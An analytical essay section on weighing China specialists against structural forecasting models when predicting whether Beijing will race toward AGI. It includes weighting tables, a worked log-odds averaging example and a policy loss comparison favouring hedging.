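### Four tests for weighting the two

A good first check on a forecast is how many comparable past cases it can draw on. Pritchett and Summers could use 142 countries to forecast China's growth, and anyone forecasting how far Chinese models trail can use dozens of releases. A race toward AGI has only a few loose parallels, such as the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, and the choice of parallel can decide the forecast. China built its first nuclear weapons in a centralized state programme in the 1960s, but dozens of competing companies built its electric car industry. A forecaster would expect Beijing to merge its AI laboratories if reasoning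 from the bomb, but not if reasoning from electric cars.

Forecasters can improve when they soon learn that they were wrong. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. It also reported that the leading American companies were much closer together than the project had expected. The project's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. Neither specialists nor modellers get such feedback about Xi's intentions, so both deserve less confidence on that subject.

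Forecasting models also deserve less trust when a handful of leaders can break a trend, as Xi did with term limits. But specialists have an advantage only if they know something about those leaders, and Xi's closed decision-making has made it harder to learn about them.

The last test is whether the relevant facts are published in Chinese. Local budgets, procurement notices and company filings often never appear in English. Someone who reads Chinese may therefore notice a merger of laboratories long before a modeller does, but won't find a secret decision in these documents.

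The weights in the table are rough judgements based on these tests. Each weight is the share of influence to give area experts, and the rest goes to structural models.

| Question | Comparable cases | Feedback | Who decides | Facts in Chinese sources | Weight on area experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far will Chinese models trail? | Dozens | Within months | Many companies | Some | 25% |
| AGI or wide use? | A few loose ones | Slow and ambiguous | A few leaders | Many | 75% |
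| Merge the laboratories? | A few | Within a year or two | A few leaders | Many | 75% |
| Make and keep an agreement? | Dozens of agreements | Clear on trade, poor on AI | A few leaders on each side | Some | 50% |
| Response to a large US lead? | None close | None so far | A few leaders | Few | 50%, with little confidence in either |

### Combining a model and an expert

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A structural model gives a 60% chance that Beijing will launch a national crash programme to build AGI by the end of 2028. An expert on Chinese policy gives it 30%. One way to combine them is to average their log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)):

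- the model: ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41
- the expert: ln(0.30 / 0.70) ≈ −0.85
- the average, with equal weights: (0.41 − 0.85) / 2 = −0.22
- as a probability again: 1 / (1 + e^0.22) ≈ 45%

The answer moves with the weights:

| Weight on the expert | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 75% | 37% |
| 100% | 30% |

The simple average and the log-odds average of 60% and 30% are both about 45%. The two methods differ when one forecaster is nearly certain. If the expert had said 1% instead of 30%, the simple average would be about 31%, but the log-odds average would be 11%. Log-odds averaging gives more influence to people who are very sure, which makes sense only if their track records justify it. Gordon Chang's near-certainty about the Party's fall would have distorted any average that included him.

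Averaging also assumes that the forecasters know mostly the same things. If two people start from even odds and each reaches 70% from completely separate evidence, their combined forecast should be about 84%, because each has evidence the other lacks. A China specialist and a modeller who have read the same scenarios do not have completely separate evidence.

### The case for relying on experts

The strongest reason to rely on experts is that the main questions about Beijing's aims depend on how much it decides AGI is worth. The race model lacks that number, and experts have the best chance of finding it out. They can also recognize a scenario that doesn't fit Chinese institutions. For example, *AI 2027* expected a state that funds many competing companies to combine them within about a year.

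Building AGI would also take visible steps, such as buying chips, supplying power and recruiting researchers. In the tests of long-range forecasts, specialists did best on nuclear weapons, which take similarly visible steps to build. A wrong forecast of a race can cause one, because in the second version of the model above, a country races if it expects its rival to.

Specialists misjudged Chinese AI in 2023, and they disagree with each other, as the Wuhan project shows. They mostly read what officials and companies choose to publish, so an expert in policy documents might be slower than others to believe that Beijing had begun a secret AGI programme.

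### The case for relying on models

Structural forecasters do not need access to Beijing, and they can say exactly what they expect, so others can grade and correct their forecasts. In the broad forecasting tests, forecasters of all kinds struggled to beat simple trend extrapolation, and the most accurate parts of *AI 2027* were extrapolated trends. The incentives of rivalry also outlast particular leaders, which matters if Xi leaves office in the next decade.

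But the structural case for a race depends on AGI being near, and forecasters' dates for it differ by more than a decade. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists Aschenbrenner's forecast of 2027 alongside even odds of AGI by 2033 from users of the forecasting site Metaculus and by 2040 from a survey of AI researchers. Forecasters also revise their dates. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that two *AI 2027* authors had pushed their dates back, then brought them forward by about a year and a half in April 2026 after AI models improved faster than they expected. They had good reasons each time, but a policy tied to their latest date would have changed direction twice.

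### Policies that survive either being wrong

A government doesn't always have to settle the argument. The table gives hypothetical losses for three American policies. Hedging means staying ahead while protecting against accidents and theft.

| Policy | Loss if Beijing is racing | Loss if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed, with fewer safety checks | 20 | 60 |
| Assume that there is no race | 80 | 5 |
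| Hedge | 30 | 15 |

Racing when Beijing isn't adds a risk of accidents without any benefit and may persuade Beijing to start. If *p* is the chance that Beijing is racing, the average losses are 60 − 40*p* for racing, 5 + 75*p* for assuming no race and 15 + 15*p* for hedging. Hedging has the lowest average loss when *p* is between 17% and 82%. That range includes the model's 60%, the expert's 30% and every weighted average of them, so with these numbers the choice of weights doesn't change the decision.

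Someone who thinks a lead of a few months would be decisive will object that hedging loses far more than 30 if Beijing is racing. Raising that figure to 55 shrinks the range in which hedging is best to between 29% and 56%. A government that relied only on the model's 60% estimate would then race, while one that gave the expert a quarter of the weight would arrive at 52% and hedge. The choice therefore depends as much on whether a short lead is decisive as on what Beijing intends, and China specialists have no special knowledge of whether a short lead is decisive.

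Several measures look useful under either forecast. Protecting model weights better, meaning the files that contain a trained model, guards against Chinese theft if there is a race and against criminals if there isn't. *AI 2027* says that no American AI project is on track to be secure against a foreign government by 2027. Testing models before release catches dangerous faults whoever is ahead, and Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange testing methods. The incident channel takes few resources to run, even if Beijing rarely uses it. Helping American companies use AI widely would strengthen the economy under Ding's theory and would also pay for research if there is a race.

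Chip controls are harder to classify. They widen America's lead if Beijing is racing, but they also push Chinese companies to build a chip industry that Washington can't control. Removing them all would be risky if the area-based reading of Beijing's aims is wrong. Relying on them alone assumes that China can't catch up without American chips, and similar forecasts have failed before, as with the stealth fighter.

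Hedging works better if officials decide in advance what evidence would change their plans. Signs of a race would include an order to China's main laboratories to pool their chips and staff, a sudden end to open releases, or a nationwide extension of the Wuhan project with a large central budget. Evidence against a race would be another two years in which dozens of companies compete, most state money goes to applications, and no such order appears. People who read Chinese documents would probably notice most of these signs first, so their expertise is worth paying for even if a government gives most of the weight to models.
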